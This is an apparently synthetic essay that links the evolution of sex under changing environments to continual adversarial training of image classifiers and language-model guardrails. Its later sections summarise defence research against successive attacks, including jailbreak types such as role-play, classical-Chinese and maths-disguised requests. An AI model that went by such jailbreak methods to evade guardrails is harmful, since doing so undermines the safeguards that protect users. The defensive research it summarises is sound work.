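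Recombination does not guarantee that a population survives random changes in its environment. *Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments* (Mehta, Piliouras and colleagues, 2015) proves this for organisms with two genes. In the paper's model, the environment follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each next environment depends only on the present one. Each environment has its own table of fitness values, and the population's size is multiplied each generation by its average fitness.

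Without mutation, the sexual population dies out with probability one. Selection in any single environment removes all but one version of each gene if the environment lasts long enough, and eventually one does. Every individual is then identical, so recombination can't produce new genotypes. In the model, every genotype has some environment in which it cannot survive, so the population dies out when that environment arrives.

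With mutation, lost gene versions keep coming back, and selection can quickly multiply the ones that suit the new conditions. Mehta and colleagues compared the size of such a population to a random walk with a slight upward bias and showed that the population has a positive probability of surviving in the long run. The theorem shows that shuffling existing variety cannot replace a supply of new variety. It does not show that sex is an advantage, because an earlier model of asexual organisms had led to the same contrast between populations with and without mutation.

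A steadily moving optimum is a different problem, because the population always moves in roughly the right direction but lags behind the optimum. Green and Mason (2013), in *The maintenance of sex*, trace the idea to the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein, who called the resulting loss of fitness the lag load. In the simplest version, the optimum moves a distance $v$ each generation and the population closes a fraction $k$ of the gap, so the gap settles at about $v/k$.

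If $v = 0.1$, a population that closes 5 per cent of the gap per generation trails by 2 units, and one that closes 10 per cent trails by 1. If $v$ doubles, they trail by 4 and 2. If recombination raises $k$, its benefit in this simple model keeps growing with the pace of change, at least until one of the populations can no longer keep up. The model has no trapping, so only recombination's other drawbacks could make it harmful when change is slow.

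Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models with a single moving optimum had already produced a lasting advantage of recombination. Their model adds local peaks, which can appear and vanish much faster or slower than the highest peak moves. Trapping on these local peaks produces the predicted loss at long reset intervals.

### Parasites and the advantage of being rare

Parasites evolve to infect common hosts, so how a host population's environment changes depends on the population itself. Researchers usually describe this with the matching-allele model, in which infection depends on how many of the parasite's alleles (versions of genes) match the host's. In the model's classic form, a parasite harms only hosts that it matches at every gene.

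With two genes there are four kinds of host, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and four corresponding kinds of parasite. Suppose that 00 and 11 each make up 40 per cent of the hosts, and 01 and 10 each make up 10 per cent. Every host meets one random parasite and loses half its offspring if the two match. If the parasites have adapted to these hosts and come in the same proportions, a common host has fitness 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and a rare host has fitness 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

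If all the hosts recombine before they meet the parasites, the two common types produce some rare offspring. Each common type's share falls from 40 to 32.5 per cent, and each rare type's share rises from 10 to 17.5 per cent. The hosts' average fitness rises, but it would fall if the parasites were still adapted to 01 and 10 from an earlier time when those types were common.

| Parasites | Average host fitness without recombination | With recombination |
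|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent each 00 and 11, 10 per cent each 01 and 10 | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 10 per cent each 00 and 11, 40 per cent each 01 and 10 | 0.920 | 0.898 |

Parasites adapt to the common hosts, rare hosts then prosper and become common, and the parasites adapt to them in turn. During this cycle, recombination helps when the common gene combinations are vulnerable to the current parasites and does harm otherwise. The benefit lasts only if hosts spend enough of their time with outdated combinations.

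The genes in the example are in linkage disequilibrium, meaning that certain versions of different genes occur together more or less often than expected by chance. Recombination's only direct genetic effect is to reduce this disequilibrium. For recombination to stay useful, the parasites must therefore keep creating new disequilibria, and it is not certain that they do. Kouyos, Salathé and Bonhoeffer (2007), in *The Red Queen and the persistence of linkage-disequilibrium oscillations*, made small changes to a standard model in which the cycles continue forever under most conditions. The cycles in linkage disequilibrium died away when hosts and parasites took turns, or when time ran continuously instead of in generations.

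Mutation and recombination made the cycles decay, and higher rates of either made them decay faster. Random fluctuations in a finite host population could keep the cycles going, but in the turn-taking model the cycles became negligibly small in very large populations. Kouyos and colleagues therefore argue that the Red Queen hypothesis can depend strongly on population size. In their simulations, which included no cost of sex, sexual hosts outcompeted asexual ones in most versions of the model, but hosts with more recombination outcompeted those with less only when selection was strong.

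Parasites can also keep evolving new gene versions instead of cycling through the same ones. In Green and Mason's model, each gene had many possible versions and the parasites mutated faster than their hosts. With 3,000 hosts, ten genes and a parasite mutation rate 100 times that of the hosts, the sexual hosts were about 2.3 times as well adapted as the clonal ones, enough to outweigh the twofold cost of sex. This advantage shrank as the parasites' mutation rate fell.

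Part of this lead comes from having two copies of every gene, which the organisms in the 2014 model lack. A clone with a helpful mutation in one copy must wait for the same improvement to arise in the other, while sexual parents can each pass on a mutated copy to the same offspring. In one set of runs with a fixed parasite, the first mutation took about 220 generations to spread among clones and the second took another 575. Sexual populations completed the whole change in about 211. Mixing the genes of single-copy organisms could not produce this benefit.

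The advantage of being rare might also weaken trapping. A population on a local peak consists mostly of one genotype, and parasites that adapt to this genotype lower its fitness, so it may stop being a peak. Nowak and colleagues mention a related possibility, disruptive selection, which can keep very different genotypes in a population and so make the population less likely to get trapped. They did not simulate either mechanism.

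### Different theories, different time scales

In the parasite example, the combined fitness of 00 and 11 shifts between higher and lower than that of 01 and 10 as the parasites evolve, so the sign of epistasis changes. Peters and Lively (1999) explain in *The Red Queen and Fluctuating Epistasis* that the sign must change every two to five generations to favor recombination.

The range is narrow because linkage disequilibrium changes quickly. When two genes recombine freely, half of any linkage disequilibrium between them disappears each generation unless selection rebuilds it. If the sign of epistasis stays the same for long, selection builds up the combinations that suit current conditions, and recombination then breaks up good ones. If the sign changed every generation, selection would have little time to build up combinations that could later become outdated. Peters and Lively simulated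 hosts and parasites and found that the sign changed every two to five generations under several of the settings they tried, and that the existing combinations were often wrong for the current conditions.

Gandon and Otto (2007), in *The evolution of sex and recombination*, likewise found that how much recombination evolves depends most on the pace of the cycles. More harmful parasites caused faster cycles, which favoured more recombination in the host. But in the simulations of *Selection for Plastic, Pathogen-Inducible Recombination in a Red Queen Model* (2021), where hosts could recombine more when infected, a full cycle took more than 25 generations even under the strongest selection. If epistasis changes sign twice per cycle, it does so at intervals of more than 12 generations, well outside the range of two to five.

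The condition $T_r \approx t_{max}$ doesn't fix a number of generations, because $t_{max}$ depends on the landscape and the population. The best pace of environmental change is slower when the landscape has fewer local peaks. The condition also doesn't require the sign of epistasis between any two particular genes to alternate.

Nowak and colleagues compare the fitness of two separate populations, whereas Peters and Lively ask whether a gene for recombination can spread inside a population that does not yet recombine. Recombination can be good for a population without spreading in it, because individuals that recombine may lose good gene combinations at once and share the later benefits with others. Nowak and colleagues let recombining and non-recombining individuals compete within one population only on fixed landscapes.

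The comparison between populations is more relevant to AI defences, because developers decide whether to mix models, so no gene for mixing has to spread. The range of two to five generations would apply to AI defences only if attacks repeatedly reversed which combinations of defences work.

### Experiments on living organisms

The clearest evidence that sex is beneficial during adaptation and stops being beneficial afterwards comes from rotifers, tiny freshwater animals that can reproduce with or without sex. In *The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments*, Becks and Agrawal (2012) used two laboratory environments that differed in salt concentration and the algae provided as food. They kept ten populations in the environment each had adapted to and moved ten others to the opposite one. Each population had roughly 3,500 to 7,500 members, and the experiment ran for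 70 days, or about 45 asexual generations.

In the populations that had moved, numbers collapsed and then recovered as the animals adapted. The rate of sex rose while adaptation was rapid and fell as it slowed. To find out why, Becks and Agrawal collected sexually and asexually produced eggs every week, raised their descendants under the same conditions and counted how many offspring those descendants had, measuring about 22,000 individuals. They let three clonal generations pass before counting so that differences between the two kinds of egg would not affect the counts.

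Immediately after the move, the descendants of sexual and asexual eggs did not differ in fitness. For one direction of the move, the descendants of sexual eggs were fitter from day 21 to day 35 and less fit by day 42. For the other, they were fitter from day 21 to day 49 and less fit by day 63. An asexual generation takes about a day and a half, so the advantage ended after 23 to 28 generations in the first case and 33 to 42 in the second. In the populations that were not moved, sexually produced animals were much less fit throughout.

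Nowak and colleagues cite this as a good match for their transitory advantage, and the timing is similar, but the cause may be different. A well-adapted population that recombines suffers some recombination load even on a smooth landscape, so a deficit at the end doesn't prove there was a local peak. The environment also changed only once, so this tests the fixed-landscape result and not the lasting advantage.

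In 2011 Levi Morran and colleagues at Indiana University ran an experiment that did include lasting change. They exposed the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that kills it. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise themselves or mate with males. Mating with another worm, called outcrossing, mixes the genes of two lineages. The bacteria could evolve along with the worms in only some of the populations.

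*Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (2017) reports that when the bacteria coevolved with the worms, outcrossing became more frequent and the bacteria became more infectious. Worms that could only fertilise themselves died out within 20 generations, according to Wolchover's *Why Do We Have Sex?*. Worms that always had to outcross never died out. A Schooner of Science's *The red queen sex and nematode worms* reports that when the bacteria did not coevolve, outcrossing rose at first and then fell back to 20 per cent, the same level as in worms that had never been exposed to the bacteria.

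An enemy that stayed the same produced a temporary advantage for recombination, much like the new environment in the rotifer experiment, while an enemy that kept evolving produced a lasting one. The comparison does not show whether the advantage lasted because the bacteria kept changing or because they changed in response to the worms, since the coevolving bacteria did both. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need a third group of worms facing bacteria that keep changing on a schedule unrelated to what the worms do.

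*Turnover in local parasite populations temporarily favors host outcrossing over self‐fertilization* (2018) partly addresses this. It took worms that had spent 30 generations adapting to one strain of the bacterium and exposed them to other strains, which ranged from less deadly to deadlier than the familiar one. As the title indicates, the benefit to outcrossing was temporary. New strains can thus restore the advantage without coevolution, but apparently each one does so only for a while, as expected if the worms adapt to it and the environment then stops changing.

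Coevolution does not always favour outcrossing either. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) found that only highly virulent coevolving parasites maintained it. In two coevolution experiments with a different bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the number of males fell and then remained stable. *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (Masri, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) traced this fall to males suffering more from the parasite. A direct disadvantage of producing mixed offspring can therefore hide any benefit from the mixing.

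An enemy can also keep the environment changing without evolving. Koch, Wagner and Becks (2020), in *Antagonistic species interaction drives selection for sex in a predator–prey system*, kept six populations of the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* for 62 days, three of them with rotifers that eat it. The rotifers all came from one asexual clone, to keep them from coevolving with the algae, but their numbers could still rise and fall. When rotifers were common, selection favoured algae that were hard to eat, for instance because they grew in clumps, and when rotifers were rare it favoured algae that grew fast.

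The algae produced sexual spores only in the three populations with rotifer predators, even though a sexual cycle took at least five days and an asexual generation only one or two. Earlier work had shown that the presence of rotifers does not trigger mating, so selection is the more likely explanation. The experiment was small, with three populations with predators and three without, but it suggests that recurrent change can favour sex even when the predator does not evolve. The change was not random, though, because the number of predators depends on how many algae there are and how well defended they are.

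The closest evidence on how a steadily moving optimum affects recombination comes from breeding experiments that Parée and Teotónio review. When breeders selected for a trait in one direction generation after generation, in one case letting only 30 of 300 individuals reproduce, recombination rates tended to increase. When they selected for a constant trait value, recombination rates fell. Both results agree with the view that recombination is useful while a population is moving toward an optimum and harmful once the population has reached it.

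None of these experiments varied the pace of change to look for a peak in recombination's advantage. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* (2021) partly addressed this by comparing the time yeast spent in each environment with the time it needed to adapt there. In a medium with the antifungal drug fluconazole, about 20 per cent of the population carried helpful changes after 48 generations. In a medium with glycerol and ethanol as food, it took 144 generations for about 15 per cent to carry them. The experimenters then switched the yeast between the two media at various intervals, some regular and some random, but they did not compare sexual with asexual populations. Their time scale also marks when adaptation is well under way, whereas $t_{max}$ marks when recombination's advantage is largest.

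No experiment since 2014 appears to have tested the predicted peak directly. Rotifers would suit such a test because the duration of their advantage from sex is known. If that advantage ends after roughly 25 to 40 generations, sex should stay advantageous when the environment switches every 15 to 25 generations, but not when it switches every 100. The test would need more than two environments, because rotifers returning to a familiar one may still carry the gene versions that worked there and could adapt to it much faster than to a new one.

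## Training a model against attacks that arrive one after another

When an old attack returns, a neural network has often retained less of its earlier adaptation than rotifers have when they return to a familiar environment. Training the network on a new attack changes the parameters that protected it against earlier ones, and much of that protection can disappear. Machine learning researchers call this forgetting. It matters because attackers can reuse old methods.

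Continual adversarial training updates a deployed model by adversarial training each time new attacks appear. It is hard to do this quickly and without the model forgetting what it learned earlier.

### A standard for keeping up

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) work towards a goal called continual adaptive robustness. Their motivating example is an organisation that deploys a classifier trained against all the attacks the organisation knows. Researchers later publish a new kind of attack that defeats the classifier. The organisation wants to fix the classifier before many people exploit the weakness, and the fix must not make it vulnerable to earlier attacks again.

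Let $T(P)$ be the time at which the defender learns of attack $P$. The attacks known at time $t$ form the set

$$K(t) = \{P : T(P) \le t\}$$

and the loss of a model $h$ at that time is

$$\mathcal{L}(h,t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{P \in K(t)} \ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\, y\big)\right]$$

This is the usual objective of adversarial training, except that the set of attacks grows instead of staying fixed. The attacked input $P(x,y,h)$ depends on $h$ because the attacker tailors it to the current model.

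The standard has three settings: a loss $\delta_{known}$ that is acceptable in normal times, a higher loss $\delta_{unknown}$ that is acceptable just after a new attack, and a grace period $\Delta t$ for recovering from it. The deployed model $h_t$ must satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{unknown} & \text{if any attack became known less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{known} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

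Suppose the loss is the share of images on which at least one known attack works, the limits are 60 and 90 per cent, and the grace period is one day. If the defender learns of a new attack at noon on Monday, the share may rise to 90 per cent, but it must return to 60 per cent or less by noon on Tuesday.

The defender can meet such a standard in two simple ways. One is to retrain from scratch on the whole list of attacks whenever it grows, which is slow and so needs a long grace period. The other is to train once for general robustness and never update, which is fast but requires a high tolerated loss.

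Under this definition, the stricter limit never applies if new attacks keep arriving less than $\Delta t$ apart, because the model is then always in a grace period. The clock also starts only when the defender learns of an attack, so any time during which attackers use it unnoticed doesn't count toward the grace period. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would need good monitoring to discover such attacks.

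### Withstanding every attack on the list

Because the formula takes a maximum, an input counts as safe only if every known attack fails on it. The share of such inputs is the model's union robustness, which cannot be calculated from the results for single attacks alone. If a model withstands attack A on 60 per cent of inputs and attack B on 50 per cent, its union robustness can be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

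The upper end applies if every input that withstands B also withstands A. At the lower end, A and B succeed on entirely different inputs, so that together they defeat 40 + 50 = 90 per cent. If the two were statistically independent, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent. In general, for robustness $a$ and $b$ against two attacks, the union robustness $u$ satisfies

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

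Union robustness can also be far below the average robustness across attacks. One classifier that Dai and colleagues trained withstood each of four attacks on an average of 42.3 per cent of images, but withstood all four on only 2.5 per cent.

### Fine-tuning, replay and a penalty

Their method starts with 100 passes through the data, using ordinary adversarial training against the attack known at the outset. Each time a new attack appears, they fine-tune the current model for 10 more passes, which is much faster than retraining from scratch.

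The fine-tuning needs a rule for choosing which attacks to train on. The simplest is to use only the newest. Other rules use replay, which means including earlier attacks in later training. The most thorough form of replay runs every known attack on each image and trains on the one that does the most damage, so the computation grows with the number of attacks. A rule from Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein takes less computation. It picks one attack per batch of images, with a probability proportional to the model's recent loss under that attack.

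Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's outputs. The outputs in question are logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty is

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

where $m$ is the number of training images and $C(x_i)$ contains every altered version of image $x_i$ that the attack allows. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda R(h)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

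The reason for the penalty is a bound on how differently two attacks can affect the same model. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the largest distances, averaged over $n$ sample images, by which attacks 1 and 2 can move the logits. If attack 1 is the more damaging, the gap between its loss $\mathcal{L}_1$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}_2$ under attack 2 is limited by

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M_1\,(d_1 + d_2) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

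Here $M_1$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the logits, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. The last term accounts for the finite sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. The probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails is at most $\rho$.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. For any one image, the losses under the two attacks differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the two sets of attacked logits. That distance is at most the sum of each set's distance from the logits of the unaltered image. If attack 1 can move the logits by up to 2 units and attack 2 by up to 3, the attacked logits are at most 5 units apart. A penalty that reduces either attack's distance therefore tightens the bound, even if the defender has seen only one of the attacks.

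The bound does not fully explain forgetting, because it compares two attacks on one model. Forgetting is a difference between the model before and after fine-tuning, which Dai and colleagues leave to future theory. A small gap also does not guarantee a good model. A classifier that gave every image the same scores would have no gap but would be useless, so the penalty has to be balanced against the ordinary loss.

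### Four attacks in a row

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and four attacks in a fixed order. The first limits the total size of the change to an image ($\ell_2$), the second warps the image slightly (StAdv), the third may change every pixel by a small amount ($\ell_\infty$), and the fourth shifts the colours (ReColor). The table gives the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly under each attack. The percentages for replay use the sampling rule that needs less computation.

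| Newest attack in training | Method | Total change | Warping | Per pixel | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | No penalty | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Warping | Newest attack only | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Per pixel | Newest attack only | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Recolouring | Newest attack only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| Total change | Penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
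| Warping | Replay and penalty | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| Per pixel | Replay and penalty | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
| Recolouring | Replay and penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone caused severe forgetting. Robustness to warping reached 54.5 per cent when warping was the newest attack, then fell to 11.2 per cent and finally to 3.9 per cent, almost as low as before the model trained on warping. Robustness to the total-change attack fell from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent but recovered fully when the model trained on the per-pixel attack. Forgetting thus depends on how much the new attack has in common with the old ones, and training on a new attack can restore robustness that was lost during training on another.

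With replay and the penalty, the same network kept 58.5 per cent against warping and did better against recolouring than the model trained on recolouring alone, so the loss was not an unavoidable trade-off between attacks.

Replay raised union robustness more than the penalty did. After all four attacks, it was 2.5 per cent with neither, 19.2 with the penalty alone, 29.4 with replay alone and 34.9 with both. The penalty's most surprising effect came before any fine-tuning, when a model trained only on the total-change attack withstood all four attacks on 31.3 per cent of images with the penalty and 1.2 per cent without it. The penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images only from 91.2 to 89.4 per cent. In the standard's terms, the penalty lowers the loss a defender has to tolerate while a new attack is unfamiliar.

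Speed is the main argument for the combined method, because other methods matched or exceeded its union robustness. Thorough replay without the penalty reached 36.0 per cent, but its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the combined method. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4 per cent and took 61 hours. The combined method took 27 hours in total, including 17 hours of initial training before any new attack appeared.

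The results also vary with the data. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the combined method ended at 42.6 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent for training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the penalty generally did not improve on replay alone. Even the best CIFAR-10 results in this sequence leave more than 60 per cent of images vulnerable to at least one of only four attacks.

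### Does the order of attacks matter?

Dai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same four attacks in a different order: per pixel, warping, recolouring, total change. Union robustness ended somewhat higher, at 38.2 per cent with replay and the penalty and 41.5 per cent with thorough replay, so the order can affect how well protected a model ends up. Training on only the newest attack still gave just 15.8 per cent.

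An earlier study, *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024), focused mainly on the order in which attacks arrive. It compared an easy attack, FGSM, which alters an image in a single step, with a hard one, PGD, which takes many small steps and recalculates the most damaging direction after each. The table shows the model's robustness to the attack it trained on first, measured after it had trained on both.

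| Dataset and order | Plain adversarial training | Their replay method | Training on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easy then hard | 96.5 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| MNIST, hard then easy | 2.6 | 96.3 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, easy then hard | 34.9 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, hard then easy | 17.1 | 43.0 | 42.6 |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model given plain training on the hard attack and then the easy one lost almost all of its defense against the hard attack, but it lost almost none of its defense against the easy attack when the order was reversed. Zhou and Hua conclude that forgetting is worse when training moves from a hard attack to an easy one. They suggest that a model can fit an easy attack too closely and get trapped in a local optimum, though they did not test this explanation.

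The raw figures exaggerate the effect on CIFAR-10, because robustness to PGD is lower than robustness to FGSM even when a model trains on both together. A fairer measure is how far plain training falls short of joint training. On CIFAR-10 the shortfall is 15 points from easy to hard and 25 from hard to easy, which supports the paper's conclusion. On CIFAR-100 the pattern reverses, with a shortfall of 11 points from easy to hard and less than 1 point from hard to easy. The order of attacks matters, but these experiments do not establish that one direction is always worse.

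This replay method is unusual because it uses no old attacks. It alters the new adversarial images with noise, rotation, cropping and similar changes, or blends two of them into one. The updated model must then give these images nearly the same class probabilities as the previous model did. The previous model therefore serves as a record of what it had learned, which is useful if privacy rules prevent the defender from keeping old training data.

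The method makes the model learn new attacks less well. When the attacks on CIFAR-10 went from hard to easy, robustness to the newer attack was 52.3 per cent with the method and 60.2 per cent with plain training.

Zhou and Hua also examined how the network represents images internally. With plain training, dog images altered by FGSM and those altered by PGD tended to fall into different clusters, so learning the new cluster could disrupt the old one. Their method brought the clusters together.

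A more recent defence instead gives each attack some parameters of its own. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) adds small trainable modules, called experts, to a large image model that otherwise stays fixed. Each attack gets its own router, a single layer that sets how much each expert contributes. A separate network predicts which router suits an incoming image. To train that network without stored images, the method keeps only the average and spread of the internal features from each earlier stage and generates artificial examples from them.

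On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of photographs, the system classified between 67 and 70 per cent of images correctly under each of five attacks after training on them in sequence. A version without the new components classified 58 per cent correctly under the newest attack and 46 to 50 per cent under the other four. After a sequence of seven attacks, the system's accuracy was 61 to 64 per cent. Separate routers contributed more to the gain than the shared experts did, which suggests that much of the forgetting comes from using one set of parameters for every attack. When experts learn a new attack, the system also averages their old and new parameters.

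In a further test, on three attacks that measure the size of a change in different ways, union robustness was 38.2 per cent. This was the same as robustness to the hardest of the three attacks alone, and the two figures also matched for every other method compared. If these figures are right, every image that withstood the hardest attack also withstood the other two. The exact match is surprising because Dai and colleagues' union figures on CIFAR-10 are always lower than the weakest single result once several attacks are known.

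### Sequences of attacks on language models

An old attack on an image classifier is a procedure, so the defender can run it again on the current model. Attacks on language models are often collections of prompts, and to replay them the defender usually has to keep the prompts or write similar ones. Much of the work on sequences of attacks concerns guardrails, which are separate, usually smaller models that screen a language model's inputs and sometimes its outputs.

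Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, updated a 137-million-parameter guardrail on ten kinds of jailbreak. A detector flags prompts that look different from the training data, and each flagged prompt triggers a small update. When they started over for each kind of jailbreak, the guardrail needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance. A single guardrail updated on all ten in turn blocked 100 per cent of the test prompts.

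Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the guardrail remembers earlier jailbreaks, but they tested each kind just after updating the guardrail on it. A similar test in Dai and colleagues' experiment would have missed most of the forgetting, since robustness to warping was still 54.5 per cent just after training on warping. The jailbreak prompts in Yang and colleagues' test were all harmful, so a guardrail that learned to block any strange prompt would pass. They also checked ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe, and found that updating only a small set of added parameters preserved performance better than updating the whole model, with a score of 85 against 80.

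Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence on retention in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which studies a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Between April and June 2026, they followed it through six new threats: three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not learned to recognise. For each threat, other models wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system kept 50 to 70 per cent of them, including every example that the current guardrail classified wrongly or with low confidence. It then trained a new guardrail from the same base model on all the data kept so far.

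The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when the guardrail misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones. A perfect score is 100.

| Threat, in order of arrival | Before training on it | Just after | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
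| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail's score did not fall by more than 0.6 points on any threat. Its performance on six general safety tests also stayed roughly level, so it did not improve by blocking everything. It scored 92 to 97 on published jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

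The company's rule for releasing an update resembles the formal standard. A new guardrail must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. But the rule compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an earlier threat could in principle fall 25 points over five updates without breaking the rule. A fixed limit, as in continual adaptive robustness, would prevent this.

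An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Those 16 to 24 hours are a real grace period, although it starts when staff confirm the threat. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other used a language with little training data, and the models that write the system's examples were weak in that language. The system failed twice on it, then handed the case to staff.

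Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, which look like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never trained on them and scored 18.8 on the territorial kind. A guardrail adapts only after something or someone has detected the attack, whereas selection acts on a population whenever the environment changes.

Restarting from the base model avoids forgetting altogether, provided the old data are still available. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) took this approach with a chatbot in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. They collected successful jailbreaks in a growing store and trained the original model on the whole store each round, explicitly to reduce forgetting. The success rate of their attacker, a model that itself learns, fell from 73 to 7 per cent. They ran only two rounds, too few to tell whether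 the approach would keep working over a long sequence of attacks.

Restarting a model also avoids loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after training on many earlier ones. A population cannot restart, so it has to adapt to each landscape from wherever the last one left it. An experiment that restarts its models every round therefore cannot show whether they would have become trapped without the restarts.

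### A list that grows and a landscape that disappears

Dai and colleagues note that forgetting is less of a limitation here than in other kinds of continual learning, because the defender's list of attacks only grows and old attacks remain available for replay. Attackers can still use the old attacks too. If the model stays the same, adding an attack to the list cannot raise its union robustness, because the model must now withstand one more attack on each input.

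In the simulations of Nowak and colleagues, a redrawing replaces the old fitness landscape with a new one, so a genotype's fitness can rise or fall. The old landscape never returns, so a population is no worse off for losing its adaptations to it.

Counting only the newest attack, rather than all known attacks, can change which method looks better. When the per-pixel attack was the newest, the classifier trained on it alone withstood it on 41.6 per cent of images, and the one trained with replay and the penalty on 36.6 per cent. If only the current environment counted, as it does in the simulations, forgetting would have been the better strategy. Against all three attacks known by then, the first classifier held out on 8.0 per cent of images and the second on 35.7 per cent.

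## Whether neural networks get stuck as populations do

A population is trapped when most of its members share the genotype of a local peak. A network trained on its own has only one set of parameters, so trapping must be defined for that set alone. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss (the gradient) and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The natural counterpart to a local peak is a local minimum, a set of parameters with a lower loss than any nearby set. If much better parameters lie further away, small downhill steps will not reach them.

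Networks can also do badly for reasons other than trapping. In a trapped population, the cause is a local peak, and the symptom is that fitness stops rising although fitter genotypes exist. The following comparison sets trapping beside four conditions that people might call "stuck".

| Condition | What happens | Same cause as trapping? | Same symptom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor local minimum | Every small change to the parameters raises the loss, though better parameters exist | Yes | Yes |
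| Robust overfitting | Robustness improves on the training examples and falls on new ones | No | In part |
| Forgetting | Training on new attacks undoes robustness to old ones | No | No |
| Loss of plasticity | After long training, the network learns new tasks less well than a fresh one would | Mostly not | Yes |

### Overfitting and forgetting

In ordinary training, the error on new examples usually keeps falling the longer a network trains. But *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images dipped briefly after the experimenters switched to smaller training steps, then rose for the rest of training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the error on attacked training images keeps falling meanwhile. This overfitting is worse when the attack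 may change each pixel more. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the overfitting to the network memorising the training labels.

The training loss of a network in this condition is still falling, so the network isn't trapped. This problem doesn't arise in the simulations of Nowak and colleagues, because selection there acts on the same fitness that the researchers measure.

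Robust overfitting is overfitting to the training examples, whereas overfitting to the attack is called catastrophic overfitting and mostly affects training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD suddenly drops to 0 per cent within a few passes through the data, while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly. This may partly explain why Zhou and Hua's MNIST model lost almost all its robustness to PGD when it trained on FGSM afterwards. They suggested a local optimum as the cause, but a model that has specialised in one attack may still improve if it trains on another.

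Forgetting is nearly the opposite of getting stuck, since the parameters move so readily that the network loses its earlier robustness. But preventing forgetting can make a network harder to change. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) protects earlier robustness by restricting the directions in which later training can move the parameters. As the number of protected directions grows, the network becomes more stable but may become less able to learn new tasks.

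### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity looks the most like trapping. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 2,000 tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 training images. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about the same as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The tasks did not get harder, so the network was learning less well. The largest of the three reported step sizes gave the best results on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network.

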